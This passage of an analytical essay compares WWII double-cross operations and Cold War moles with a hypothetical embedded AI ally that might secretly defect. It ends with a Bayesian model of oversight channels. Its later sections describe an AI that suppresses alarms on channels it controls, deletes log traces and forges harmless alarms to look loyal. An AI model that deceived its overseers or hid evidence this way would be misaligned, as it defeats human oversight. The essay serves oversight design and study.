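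The distance between officers in the field and headquarters made errors harder to notice. The officer who knew an agent's history often forwarded the agent's reports without studying them closely, and headquarters did not know the case well enough to spot a contradiction. Sometimes headquarters may not even have known which agent a report came from.

Wrong predictions did surprisingly little harm to the agents' credibility. MI5's agents repeatedly reported preparations to invade Norway, and MI5 expected the Germans to stop trusting them when no invasion came. But the Germans could suppose that the Allies had changed their plans, or that an honest agent had seen a British bluff and reported it accurately. Each time, either explanation was more plausible than that the agent had been lying to them for years.

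MI5 deliberately made obvious blunders in running SCRUFFY, a Belgian seaman, as a double agent. It hoped that the Germans would see through him and conclude that MI5 was bad at running double agents, which would make its other agents look genuine. The Germans went on trusting him, and MI5 had to drop the case.

British case officers were prone to the same weakness. Masterman says that a keen officer could become obsessed with his own agent and unwilling to sacrifice him for the general good. The difference was that MI5 controlled its agents centrally and could overrule the officer.

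### GARBO and the Normandy landings

GARBO was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard who offered to spy for Britain in January 1941. When British officials turned him down, he offered himself to the Germans, planning to deceive them. They thought they had sent him to England, but he stayed in Lisbon and wrote his reports using a guidebook, a map and an old railway timetable. He could not convert pence into shillings, so his expense claims looked odd, but the Germans trusted him. MI5 brought him to Britain in April 1942.

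GARBO and his case officer, Tomás Harris, went on to invent a large network of helpers, twenty-eight by Andrew's count. Nobody could arrest or bribe an imaginary agent, but GARBO still had to explain to the Germans why one failed to report something. When the agent in Liverpool could have seen preparations for the North African landings, GARBO reported that the agent was ill and later that he had died. MI5 put a death notice in the local newspaper, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the widow.

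By the spring of 1944 the Allies could not hide that they would land somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. They tried to make the Germans expect a later date and a landing at the eastern end of that coast, in the Pas de Calais, the part of France closest to England. After the real landing in Normandy, they wanted the Germans to believe that a bigger one would follow in the Pas de Calais.

The false threat came from the First United States Army Group, supposedly stationed in south-east England. It included one real American army, which later left for France, and many imaginary units. The agents reported divisional signs, headquarters and train movements, and left German staff officers to infer a plan to attack Calais. An agent who spent her weekends in Bristol said that she saw hardly any troops in the south-west, although many of the real invasion forces were there. Once the fighting started,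 the Germans could check the agents' reports on real units against Allied prisoners and the insignia on Allied troops. Those reports proved accurate, which made the false ones easier to believe.

On 9 June, three days after the landings, GARBO sent a long report and asked for it to go urgently to the German High Command. He said he had consulted all his agents, and claimed that the Allies had had seventy-five divisions in Britain on the day of the invasion, when the true number was about fifty. He pointed out that no unit of the First United States Army Group was fighting in Normandy, and concluded that the landing there was a diversion.

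German troop movements fitted the deception. Germany moved one armoured division from north-west of Paris to the Somme and another from Turnhout to Ghent, and cancelled an infantry division's orders to move. Masterman estimates that Germany kept about seven divisions in the Pas de Calais for a fortnight when it might have sent them to Normandy. Andrew reports that four weeks after the landings, MI5 told Churchill that Germany had stopped or recalled divisions because of the supposed threat. On 11 June Berlin told Madrid that GARBO's recent reports had all proved correct and were especially valuable.

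Historians disagree about how much of this GARBO caused. Roger Hesketh, who worked on the deception and wrote its internal history, concluded that the message of 9 June was decisive. Mary Kathryn Barbier and Craig Bickell, writing much later, give the deception less credit. German commanders had their own reasons to expect an attack in the Pas de Calais. It offered the shortest crossing and a direct route to Germany's industrial region, and Germany's V-1 launching sites were there. Many of the divisions there also had little transport, and Allied aircraft were attacking the roads and railways they would have used.

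The documents support both sides to some extent. GARBO's message reached Hitler's headquarters, where an intelligence officer wrote on it that it confirmed a view already held there. Also on 9 June, Field Marshal Rommel rejected a subordinate army's alarm about Cherbourg because the High Command expected a big landing further up the coast within days. So the message probably didn't create the belief in a second landing, but it may have strengthened that belief while Germany was deciding what to do with its reserves.

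A second landing was believable only if the Allies had enough troops left in Britain, so the false count of divisions seems to me more important than the message. No German document settles that judgement, and a strict account can leave it out.

The agents had been reporting those imaginary troops for months. A German map of Allied forces dated 15 May 1944, which the Allies later captured in Italy, shows how completely the Germans believed the reports. False radio traffic and dummy landing craft also supported the story, and Masterman declines to say how much each contributed.

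### Did some Germans know?

Some Abwehr officers had suspicions. According to Masterman, information the British obtained after the war suggested that some of them "wilfully shut their eyes", because they preferred having disloyal agents to having none.

At least one Abwehr officer, Johann Jebsen, knew for certain that his friend TRICYCLE was working for the British, and by September 1943 Jebsen was helping them himself. He told them enough about GARBO to have led to GARBO's arrest, had MI5 not already been running GARBO as a double agent. This was awkward for MI5, because if GARBO stayed free, Jebsen could work out that he was under British control. Early in May 1944 MI5 learned that the Germans had tricked Jebsen into leaving Portugal and had taken him to Germany. MI5 closed down TRICYCLE's group and waited to see whether its other double agents would survive. The invasion came before the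 Germans had made sense of the case.

SNOW's case is harder to interpret. He came back from Lisbon in 1941 saying that his German controller had accused him of working for the British and that he had confessed everything. Yet the Germans had given him £10,000. MI5 thought he had most likely invented the confession, but a sceptic could take the money as a sign that the Abwehr knew and chose to carry on.

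Some writers go further and argue that German officers who opposed Hitler passed on reports they knew were false. They point to Colonel Alexis von Roenne, who headed the section that estimated Allied strength for the German army. The regime executed him after the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. His section did overestimate the number of Allied divisions, but the evidence that he intended this to harm Hitler is weak.

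Even if all these suspicions were well founded, an officer who recognised a false agent and said nothing left the High Command as badly informed as one who noticed nothing. If the High Command had known, it could have inferred the opposite of what the agents reported and moved its reserves to Normandy. The sceptics may be right about several Abwehr officers, but the deception still worked. Their argument would help explain why, since it suggests that the fraud could survive being noticed as long as the people who noticed it had reasons to keep quiet.

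### The German operation in the Netherlands

The Germans deceived Britain in the same way. In March 1942 they arrested Huub Lauwers in The Hague. He was a Dutch radio operator for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that supported sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr got him to keep transmitting under German control.

SOE had prepared for this by giving each operator a security check, a small deliberate mistake that he put into genuine messages and left out if he was sending under duress. Lauwers left his out and expected London to notice, but London carried on as before and told him to prepare for another agent, whom a German reception party caught when he parachuted in. The Germans then used captured radios and codes to arrange further drops. Over about twenty months they caught some fifty agents, most of whom they later killed.

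SOE's Dutch section had excuses for ignoring the missing checks, since genuine operators forgot them too and poor reception garbled many messages. But the section also wanted its network to be real. Leo Marks, who was in charge of SOE's codes, became suspicious because the Dutch agents made almost none of the coding mistakes that frightened people normally make, but the drops continued.

Two prisoners escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland, where they reported what had happened. The Germans used one of the captured radios to tell London that the two men were working for the Gestapo, and when they got to England the British locked them up. Giskes ended the operation on 1 April 1944 with a mocking message to London.

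MI5 worried that its own agents might hide warnings in their messages, so it changed dates and wording to remove any warning an agent had not admitted to. In the Netherlands the warning got through, but the people who received it explained it away. Giskes had no equivalent of Bletchley Park and did not need one, because each new agent who parachuted into his custody showed him that London still believed the messages.

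More suspicion would not have fully solved the problem. Andrew recounts that in 1943 Moscow wrongly decided that its best spies in Britain were part of a double cross.

### The conditions for success

Masterman thought that Britain had been extraordinarily lucky and that such a combination of circumstances "will surely not occur again". The British success depended on eight conditions, and whether an embedded AI ally could meet them is a separate question:

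1. MI5 controlled practically all of Germany's agents in Britain, so no genuine agent contradicted the false ones.
2. Germany's other sources could not check the most important lies, or Germany trusted them less than its agents.
3. MI5 had true information to give away, and people with enough authority to approve its release.
4. Decrypts showed MI5 which reports the Germans believed.
5. One organisation saw all the messages, kept full records and prevented contradictions.
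6. The officers who were best placed to expose the agents had reasons to defend them.
7. The main lie agreed with what German commanders already expected.
8. The secret lasted until the invasion, and MI5 was patient enough to save its best agents for it.

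## Spies inside the service that was looking for them

MI5 deceived the Abwehr from outside, by taking over the agents who reported to it. A hostile power can also work from inside, by placing or recruiting an agent in an opposing intelligence service, which is called penetration. In the right office, such an agent can read what the service knows about its enemies and influence what it does about them. His superiors may even ask him to look for the leak he is causing. The Coastal League's position is closer to penetration, because the League's AI sorts the alerts that might reveal the AI's own defection.

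How much a spy could control depended on the spy's job. Heinz Felfe in West Germany and Kim Philby in Britain handled cases that could have exposed them. In the United States, Aldrich Ames helped judge whether the CIA's sources were genuine, and Ana Montes wrote analysis for the Pentagon. Robert Hanssen of the FBI mostly just read files.

### The successes Moscow gave Felfe

Felfe had been a Nazi intelligence officer and had served in the Netherlands under one of the men behind the radio deception of SOE. In 1951 he joined the organisation that became the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. He worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service, throughout his ten years there, and for six of them he was deputy chief of the section responsible for countering Soviet espionage.

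The fullest account is the CIA's *KGB Exploitation of Heinz Felfe* (1969), a secret study for the agency's own officers. The CIA had supervised the West German service until 1956 and lost operations through Felfe, so it knew the case well but was hardly neutral about who had been naive. Felfe confessed only to what investigators could prove, and much of the study's account of Soviet motives is inference.

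Felfe's post let him read the BND's cases against Soviet intelligence. The KGB arranged for him to succeed so that it could get more out of him. The BND had a source code-named LENA, an East German publisher and political functionary who was secretly working for the KGB. In January 1954, shortly after Felfe moved to headquarters, LENA reported that the Soviets had recruited him to build a spy network in the West German government. This report made LENA a counter-espionage case, which Felfe took over. The CIA believed that Felfe's immediate superior, who assigned him such cases, was probably another Soviet agent.

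LENA became the BND's most important counter-espionage case and made Felfe's reputation. LENA's Soviet case officers seemed to talk too freely, and they gave away several real Soviet and East German agents. The network LENA was building for them had only one recruit inside the government, an ailing man in the Press Office who collected papers from waste baskets. The BND got the impression that the KGB was clumsy and learning little in Bonn.

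The case also gave Felfe reasons to ask for information. A double agent needs something true to hand over, as MI5 had found, and Felfe worked out the BND's procedure for releasing it. He got a statement from the federal attorney general that anything the other side demonstrably knew was no longer secret. A KGB officer then only had to tell LENA that the Soviets already knew about some subject, and Felfe could argue for handing the material over. Through the discussions about what to release, he learned political secrets he would not otherwise have seen. If the government refused to release something, he passed it to the KGB himself.

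Felfe could investigate West German officials in a similar way. The KGB would tell LENA to find out about a particular official, LENA would report the request to the BND, and Felfe would have a good reason to look the official up in West German and Allied files. He would then send the results to the KGB. At a later meeting, LENA would hear that the Soviets had lost interest.

Felfe suppressed and slanted information, but many of his opportunities came from signs of Soviet activity that the KGB fabricated so that the BND would send the case to him. He could also draw in other services. When the KGB suspected that the CIA had an agent in an East Berlin housing office, Felfe placed a newspaper advertisement for secretaries from the eastern sector. The suspected agent's secretary replied, presumably on KGB instructions. Felfe told the CIA that he planned to recruit her, and the CIA asked him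 to stop because it already employed her boss.

The CIA's Berlin base had been running operations on its own against the KGB's East German headquarters at Karlshorst. Felfe kept offering information about Karlshorst and asking the base to check it, and eventually got a general briefing on the whole programme. The CIA concluded that he and the KGB had largely compromised the programme.

The Soviets were willing to lose agents in exchange for Felfe's help. In one joint operation, the West Germans arrested five Soviet military intelligence agents and identified about 200 more suspects. The KGB gave Felfe a rare bonus for his part in the operation, even though it looked like a Western success. He had supplied evidence that led to the arrest of a Soviet officer whom the West was hoping to win over, and he had shown the KGB how the Western services coordinated their work.

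The KGB may have sacrificed his colleague Ludwig Albert to protect him. In February 1954 a KGB officer, Petr Deryabin, defected to the Americans. He knew that the KGB had agents code-named "Peter" and "Paul" in the West German service, but not who they were. Four months later, the KGB arranged for police to find a hidden report on the personnel and operations of a BND field base, and sent a man to collect it so that the police would catch him. The police worked out that the Soviets had staged the discovery. But the report was accurate, so someone must have supplied the information.

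Felfe played an important part in the search for that person, which led to Albert, a senior officer at the base. Police arrested Albert in 1955 after an East German agent named him, and Albert later killed himself. Evidence in his home confirmed that he had been working for an Eastern service. The CIA thought the KGB had probably sacrificed him to divert attention from Felfe, but could not prove it. Albert had also correctly accused Felfe of being a Soviet agent, but few people were likely to believe him once he had been exposed as a spy himself.

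Other warnings did not depend on Albert. The British had employed Felfe after the war and dropped him in 1950, partly because he tried to sell their information to other intelligence agencies and to journalists. Their files did not reach the BND until 1961. The CIA thought a thorough check of his name might have been enough to expose him. Several of its liaison officers found the BND's Soviet cases odd at the time, and the one responsible for the BND's security thought they "smelled". Inside the BND, strict limits on sharing information kept anyone from connecting the evidence.

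Felfe's case therefore shows a weakness in control by invention. A spy who only reads files and keeps quiet may leave very little for an analyst to notice, but Felfe and the KGB left a long series of strange operations that all seemed to benefit the same section. They also made mistakes. One plan to turn the BND against another West German service failed because the East Germans misjudged which service controlled the agent they meant to use.

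A lead from a CIA source inside Polish intelligence, usually identified as Michał Goleniewski, finally exposed Felfe. Felfe could influence his own service's inquiries and some of its dealings with the CIA, but not what a Polish officer told the Americans. Police arrested him in November 1961.

### Volkov's letter reaches Philby

In September 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer under cover as vice-consul in Istanbul, offered to defect to Britain. In return for money and asylum, he promised to name Soviet agents in Britain, including two in the Foreign Office and seven in British intelligence. One of them, he wrote, was doing the work of a counter-espionage section head in London. He gave the British about three weeks to reply.

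Volkov knew that the Soviets were reading some British ciphers, so he insisted that nobody mention him in a telegram. The British therefore sent his offer to London by diplomatic bag, which took up much of the three weeks. The head of MI6, Stewart Menzies, gave it to Kim Philby, the officer responsible for Soviet counter-espionage. Philby had been a Soviet agent since 1934 and was quite possibly the section head Volkov had in mind.

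Philby could not suppress the letter because diplomats in Istanbul and his own chief had read it, but he could warn the Soviets and slow the British response. He told his Soviet contact and then suggested that MI6 send someone to Turkey. Menzies first wanted to send an officer in Cairo, but the man refused to fly, so Philby went instead. Bad weather delayed him further. By the time he arrived and the consulate tried to reach Volkov, Soviet officers had flown Volkov and his wife to Moscow, apparently drugged and on stretchers, and Volkov did not survive.

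Philby then wrote the explanation, suggesting that Volkov might have given himself away or that the Soviets might have bugged his rooms. A British diplomat in Istanbul suspected that Philby was incompetent or worse, but his doubts had no effect. Much of the detail comes from the memoir Philby published from Moscow in 1968, in which he had reason to make himself look clever. British files released since then support the outline, but they do not settle whether a quick and honest officer would have reached Volkov in time, because the diplomatic bag had already taken so many days.

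Philby's later exposure began with evidence that he could read but not change. From 1949 he was MI6's representative in Washington, where American codebreakers had begun to read wartime Soviet telegrams. He learned that they were close to identifying a British diplomat, Donald Maclean, as a spy, and this advance notice let him help Maclean. The Soviets got Maclean out in May 1951, but Guy Burgess, who had been living in Philby's house, fled with him, and the escape made Philby the obvious suspect.

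MI6 made Philby resign but could not prove the case against him, and in 1955 the foreign secretary told Parliament that he had no reason to conclude that Philby was a traitor. The most damaging new evidence came in 1962, when Flora Solomon, an old friend, told British security that Philby had tried to recruit her before the war. An MI6 colleague confronted him in Beirut in January 1963. Philby made a partial confession and escaped to Moscow, more than seventeen years after Volkov's letter.

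### Hanssen reads about the hunt

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He worked twice in the unit that analysed Soviet intelligence, where he could read about the FBI's most sensitive sources. In October 1985 he told the KGB that two of its officers, Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin, were helping the FBI. Ames had already named both men that June, and the Soviets later executed them.

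From 1995 Hanssen worked at the State Department, where he had little to do, no real supervisor and a computer connected to the FBI's case files. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, he repeatedly searched the files for his own name and address and for the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. When he found nothing, he could tell that no file on the system connected him with espionage.

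In the spring of 1999, Hanssen came across documents on the FBI's computer system about its search for a Russian spy, who was Hanssen himself. The investigators had not meant to put their documents there, but many had ended up on the system through mistakes and poor training. Within a day Hanssen knew the name of their suspect, a CIA officer. He later said he went back to spying partly to warn the Russians and save the man, and partly for the excitement. He was also short of money, and the Russians paid him $50,000 that August.

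Hanssen had only read access. He could not remove the investigators' files, and his searches left a trail in the system's audit log. He repeatedly looked up his own address and a set of drop sites, which would have been hard to explain innocently. But the FBI did not review the log unless someone had already made an allegation. In the League, a human officer who checked the access log might notice a similar pattern, unless the AI that keeps the log had removed it.

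The inspector general's public summary confirms that Hanssen gave the KGB an FBI report on possible Soviet penetrations, which would have shown Moscow how much the FBI suspected. The summary does not describe him as being in charge of the search for himself, though popular accounts often do. Those accounts usually refer to a late-1980s study of old allegations that the Soviets had penetrated the FBI.

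The FBI did much of the damage to its own inquiries. Late in 1986 it learned that Martynov and Motorin were under arrest, and it set up a six-person task force to find out why. Because the FBI's records were so poor, the team could not establish which employees had known about the two men, and it therefore investigated none of them. In September 1987 the team reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although it had not discovered how the Soviets had identified the men.

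The study of old allegations began with the 1950s and had only reached the 1960s by late 1988. The FBI abandoned it the next summer. Another study examined more than fifty operations that had gone wrong since 1986. It suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely explanation, though Hanssen had caused most of the important failures. The guess was reasonable because Ames was spying inside the CIA, but he did not account for all the failures.

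After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI was still looking for another spy, and it again expected to find him at the CIA. It settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA counter-intelligence officer. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General thought he was an understandable first choice, given what the FBI knew. Years of investigation found no conclusive evidence against him, but the investigators became more certain of his guilt. They read some of his ambiguous behaviour as suspicious and believed that an objective process had identified him.

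Several senior managers had serious doubts about the case against Kelley but deferred to the investigators. The FBI sent the Justice Department a seventy-page report that did not mention these doubts, and asked whether the department could prosecute him. The CIA suspended Kelley for well over a year before the FBI cleared him. During that time, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees in connection with the search.

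Hanssen had not planted the theory or steered anyone towards Kelley. The FBI was slow to suspect itself, much as American analysts in Iran had been slow to question the Shah's strength. Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor in 1990 about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house and other worrying incidents, but the supervisor did nothing. In 1993 Hanssen walked up to a Soviet-trained military intelligence officer in a garage, said he was from the FBI and offered him secrets. The Russians took it for a provocation and complained to Washington. The FBI investigated, and Hanssen followed its progress on the computer.

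In 2000 a former Russian intelligence officer sold the FBI material from Moscow's files about the unidentified spy in the bureau, reportedly for $7 million. It included a recorded telephone call and a plastic bag with Hanssen's fingerprints on it. Agents expected to hear Kelley on the recording, but they recognised Hanssen's voice. Once the FBI suspected Hanssen, it gave him a new job at headquarters, where it could watch him more closely. Agents arrested him on 18 February 2001.

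### Ames and the reports that reached the White House

In September 1983 Aldrich Ames became head of the CIA branch responsible for counter-intelligence in Soviet operations. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he regularly reviewed whether the CIA's Soviet sources were genuine and whether the Soviets had discovered them, and for this work he had access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers.

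Ames began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. That year he betrayed ten American agents, and at least nine people died as a result, according to figures that CIA director John Deutch gave ten years later. Ames also told the Soviets how the CIA checked whether an agent was genuine, so any source they sent to the CIA afterwards could prepare for the tests.

After losing so many agents within months, the CIA considered broken codes, hidden microphones and a spy on its staff as causes. It was slow to pursue the last possibility, partly because its earlier hunt for moles under James Angleton had done so much harm. In 1987 the KGB had one of its officers, Aleksandr Zhomov, offer to sell the CIA an explanation, apparently to protect Ames. His documents attributed the arrests to good Soviet surveillance and luck.

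With the real agents dead, in prison or under KGB direction, Moscow could choose the contents of many of the reports the CIA still received from the Soviet Union. It sent new sources it controlled and used some of the old ones. Much of what they reported was true, and some of it was probably false.

The CIA's rules allowed it to pass on information from sources it knew or suspected the KGB controlled, as long as the reports said clearly where the information came from. Deutch (1995), in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, admitted that officers had often failed to do this. Some of the most sensitive reports had gone out with no warning about the source.

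According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995), Deutch disclosed that December that the CIA had found 35 inadequately labeled reports from sources it believed the Soviets controlled, and another 60 from sources it only suspected. He said three of these 95 reports had gone to a president. A month earlier, in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports*, Arlen Specter, the Senate intelligence committee's chairman, had put the number at eleven. The reports covered the years from 1986 to 1994, and at least one went to Bill Clinton shortly before he took office.

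A few officers who prepared reports in the CIA's Soviet division left out most of the missing labels, and one of them was responsible for 27. Ames had given the KGB control over what entered the channel, and these officers hid that control from their readers. Some apparently believed that they had weeded out the false material and that a warning would put readers off valuable information. They may have been right about individual reports, but an official who doesn't know that Moscow chose a report cannot ask why Moscow wanted him to have it.

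Specter first claimed that the reports had exaggerated Soviet weapons and caused the United States to waste billions of dollars. His counterpart in the House, Larry Combest, replied that there was no evidence of false information. He believed the KGB had sent true reports to make its agents look reliable, and that no single weapons decision had resulted from them. Intelligence officials added that new weapons take years to develop and involve too many people for a few reports to be decisive.

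Deutch took a position between them. He said that the reports could have influenced programmes costing billions, but that their effect had ranged from negligible to measurable "only on the margin". The damage assessment found no major case in which the Soviets had used the reports to get a concession in arms control talks. Specter and the committee's vice chairman, Bob Kerrey, objected that the CIA had not fully reviewed every suspect report and that the State Department had taken no part in the survey of readers.

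On the evidence available, Specter's first claim was too strong. But Combest's reply is incomplete, because true reports can mislead if someone hostile selects them. MI5 had GARBO send the Germans accurate information so that they would believe him later, and accurate reports about the best Soviet weapons could lead a reader to overrate the rest. The Soviet military was declining, and Deutch said that losing its agents had made it harder for the United States to see how far it had declined.

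It is also unclear whether the KGB wanted to look stronger. In *The CIA*, a 1995 opinion article, Powers pointed out that competing with American military spending had helped bankrupt the Soviet Union, so frightening Washington into spending more would have been a strange way to help it. He thought the KGB might instead have been working against Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to end the arms race, which would have meant deceiving its own leader as well as the Americans. He had no direct evidence for this.

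The CIA's inspector general held three former directors, William Webster, Robert Gates and James Woolsey, responsible for failing to supervise the reporting. They protested that they could not have known the sources were under Soviet control until the agency understood what had gone wrong in 1985 and 1986. Powers found that reasonable at first sight but argued that any experienced intelligence officer knows what it means when his agents suddenly disappear. He suspected that the directors kept the reports coming because the White House would have asked why the reports had stopped. He conceded that nobody had proof that would stand up in court.

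The directors' defence is stronger for the 60 suspected reports than for the 35. Someone at the CIA already believed that the Soviets were controlling the sources of those 35, so the agency could have labelled them without solving the mystery of 1985. The directors may never have learned of this belief. If so, the officers who left out the labels had kept it from their own chiefs as well as from the president.

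The case against Ames came largely from his bank records. He had paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000. In 1992 the CIA's investigators compared the dates of his deposits with the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat, and found that he had deposited $9,000 the day after one of them. Ames had reported some of the lunches himself, because the meetings were part of his official work.

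Even then, their March 1993 report presented him only as one of forty CIA employees who had known about the lost operations. Powers writes that information from Soviet intelligence sources pointed towards him a few months later. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

### Montes and the analysis of Cuba

Ana Montes spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001 while working at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, where she became the leading analyst on Cuba. She read secret documents at work, memorised what mattered and typed it up at home, so she didn't have to carry papers out of the building. She also gave the Cubans the identities of American officers working undercover.

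Her job let her influence the last stage of the channel, where analysts turn reports into a judgement. In 1998 she helped prepare a Pentagon assessment that Cuba no longer posed a significant conventional military threat to the United States. After her arrest, critics said Cuba had in effect helped write the American view of Cuba.

That is possible, but the assessment was also defensible. Cuba's armed forces had shrunk badly after the country lost Soviet aid, and analysts who were not spies agreed that they were weak. Auditors reading one paper would have trouble telling whether it reflected Montes's loyalty to Cuba or her expertise, because an honest analyst might have written the same sentences. They would have to compare many of her judgements with what the evidence supported, and look for errors that consistently favoured Cuba. Other analysts also contributed to the agency's assessments,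 so she never had complete influence over what those assessments said.

A colleague became suspicious of Montes in 1996, after Cuban fighters shot down two small planes belonging to an exile group. Scott Carmichael, who investigated security cases for the agency, interviewed her but found too little evidence to pursue the case. Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. The FBI had a few details about the agent, which by most accounts came from intercepted Cuban messages. Carmichael searched his agency's records for someone who matched those details and found Montes. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, before she could see the plans for the war in Afghanistan.

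### What exposed them

In each case, the most important evidence came through a channel that the spy could not control. The evidence against Felfe came from a Polish officer, and the evidence against Hanssen came from a file in Moscow. Montes could slant a paper about Cuba, but she could not change a Cuban message that the Americans had intercepted. Ames did not control his bank's records, and Philby could not alter the Soviet telegrams or stop an old friend from talking.

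Part of this pattern is true almost by definition, since a spy who controls a channel will try to keep it from exposing him. The cases are more useful as evidence about the channels he did not control. Most of those channels carried a warning years before anyone acted. The British had their files on Felfe, Hanssen's brother-in-law had reported the cash, and the FBI's computer had logged Hanssen's searches. But the services were reluctant to suspect their own people until they had a source inside the other side's service, or evidence nearly as specific.

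A service's own procedures can sometimes serve as the independent channel that exposes a spy, provided that he does not run them. In 1995 a CIA officer named Harold Nicholson did badly on routine polygraph tests, and the investigation that followed showed that he was spying for Russia. But the polygraph is not a dependable substitute for a source in Moscow, since Ames had passed two such tests while he was spying.

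Ames's lunches with a Soviet diplomat come closest to a real exception. His own reports supplied some of the dates that investigators matched with his deposits. He had to report the meetings because they were official, and leaving them out would have been risky if the FBI was watching the diplomat. The Soviet operations around Felfe could have been another exception, because the false cases contained signs of their purpose. More than seven years after Felfe's arrest, the CIA argued that examining these cases more closely could have exposed him earlier.

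These cases also include only spies who were caught. Suppose ten spies worked against services with a good source in Moscow and ten against services without one, and only the first ten were caught. The known cases would suggest that an outside source always exposes a spy, even though half the spies escaped. Five famous cases cannot show how often a service has such a source, or how many spies retire before it gets one.

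Occasionally a government collapses and spies who had gone undetected are exposed. Gabriele Gast, a senior analyst of Soviet affairs at the BND, spied for East Germany for well over a decade. The West Germans arrested her in 1990, after an East German intelligence officer identified her as his state was dissolving. If East Germany had lasted longer, she might have finished her career without being caught.

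A service can also conclude too late that it had a spy. In the late 1980s the FBI concluded, in a study it never finished, that there had been two penetrations of the bureau before 1964. The Moscow Times' *Ames Secrets Did Not Harm Security* reported that Ames, asked in a prison interview whether other moles remained in the CIA, answered "Probably". Ames had been in prison for less than a year and had an obvious interest in seeming less exceptional, but Hanssen was still working at the FBI at the time.

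## What the absence of warning proves

In 1987, an FBI task force reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the bureau. That was reassuring only if the task force would probably have found a spy had there been one. The same condition applies to the League chair's forty calm summaries. The chair can use probability theory to work out how reassuring they are, if the chair can roughly estimate how the channels behave.

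### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells us how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. If the chair thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is defecting, the odds of defection are 1 to 9. To get the new odds, the chair multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the AI is defecting divided by the probability of seeing it if the AI is loyal.

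Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA research on using the theorem to warn of attacks, in which he took part as an analyst. In his example, foreign troops move to a border, and an analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of war double. Evidence with a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, however dramatic it looks. Zlotnick thinks such evidence is common late in a crisis. Once weeks of threats have convinced an analyst that a big power is at least mounting a serious bluff, troop movements are almost as likely if it is bluffing as if it is about to invade.

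The absence of a warning is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that the chair would hear nothing if the AI were defecting, divided by the probability of hearing nothing if it were loyal.

### Five channels and a quiet month

Suppose the League has n channels that could reveal a defection, and k of them pass through the AI. If the AI is defecting, each channel picks up enough to raise an alarm during a given month with probability d. On the k channels it controls, the AI stops such an alarm with probability s. An alarm on one of those channels therefore reaches the chair with probability d(1 − s), and the chance that the chair hears nothing from any channel all month is

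(1 − d(1 − s))^k × (1 − d)^(n − k)

The first factor covers the channels the AI controls, and the second covers the rest. If s is 0, the AI stops no warnings, so its control makes no difference. If s is 1, the first factor equals 1, because the channels it controls carry no warning whatever the AI is doing.

In this example there are five channels, and each raises an alarm with probability 0.4 if the AI is defecting and 0.02 if it is loyal. The chair initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is defecting. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for an embedded AI ally.

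If the AI controls none of the channels, the probability of a month without alarms is 0.6^5, or about 0.08, if it is defecting and 0.98^5, or about 0.90, if it is loyal. The likelihood ratio is 0.086, so a month without alarms lowers the odds of defection from 1:9 to about 1:105, and the chance of defection from 10% to 0.9%. The table shows how this evidence weakens as the AI controls more channels. In the middle column, the AI stops every alarm on the channels it controls. In the right-hand column, it also forges harmless alarms there, at the rate a loyal system would produce them.

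| Channels the AI controls | Chance of defection after silence, all alarms stopped | The same, with a normal rate of false alarms forged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 10.0% |

With four channels suppressed, nearly all the remaining reassurance comes from the fifth, so its quality matters a great deal. If it would catch four defections in five instead of two, silence would lower the chance of defection to 2.4%. That is lower than it would be with two ordinary channels outside the AI's control.

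Much also depends on s, which the third premise of the argument from control concerns. The argument works only if the ally is good at spotting what would give it away. If the AI recognised and stopped only half of the alarms on its four channels, the chair's estimate would be 2.9% after a quiet month.

In the last row, silence makes the chair more suspicious because complete silence is slightly more likely when the AI is suppressing warnings. Five loyal channels would raise at least one false alarm in about one month out of ten, whereas an AI that suppresses everything would never let one through.

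An AI that understood this would forge some alarms so that it looked exactly like a loyal system on the channels it controls. Silence and alarms on those channels would then both have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither would give the chair any evidence about whether the AI is loyal. If the AI can tell harmless alarms from dangerous ones, it might not need to forge any, because it could get the same result by letting only the harmless ones through.

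Knowing who controls a channel matters even more when the channels disagree. Suppose the four controlled channels are quiet and the fifth raises an alarm. A chair who believes all five are honest will weigh the four quiet channels against the alarm and put the chance of defection at 24%, while a chair who knows the AI would have suppressed alarms on those four will put it at 71%. Real chairs who trust all five may put the chance even lower than 24%, because, as Zlotnick points out, analysts judge whether a report is accurate partly by whether they already believe what it implies. In 1962 an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to send missiles to Cuba had an easy reason to doubt refugees who said they had seen them.

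### Shared errors and stale evidence

The formula multiplies the channels' probabilities together, which is correct only if the channels err independently. This is a strong assumption, because it requires that when the AI is defecting, one channel's failure to notice doesn't make another's failure more likely. If all five channels report from the same access log, they will all miss whatever the log missed. Even if the AI suppresses none of them, they provide only as much evidence as one channel, and their silence lowers the chance of defection only to 6.4%. This is about the same result as if the AI had suppressed four of five independent channels.

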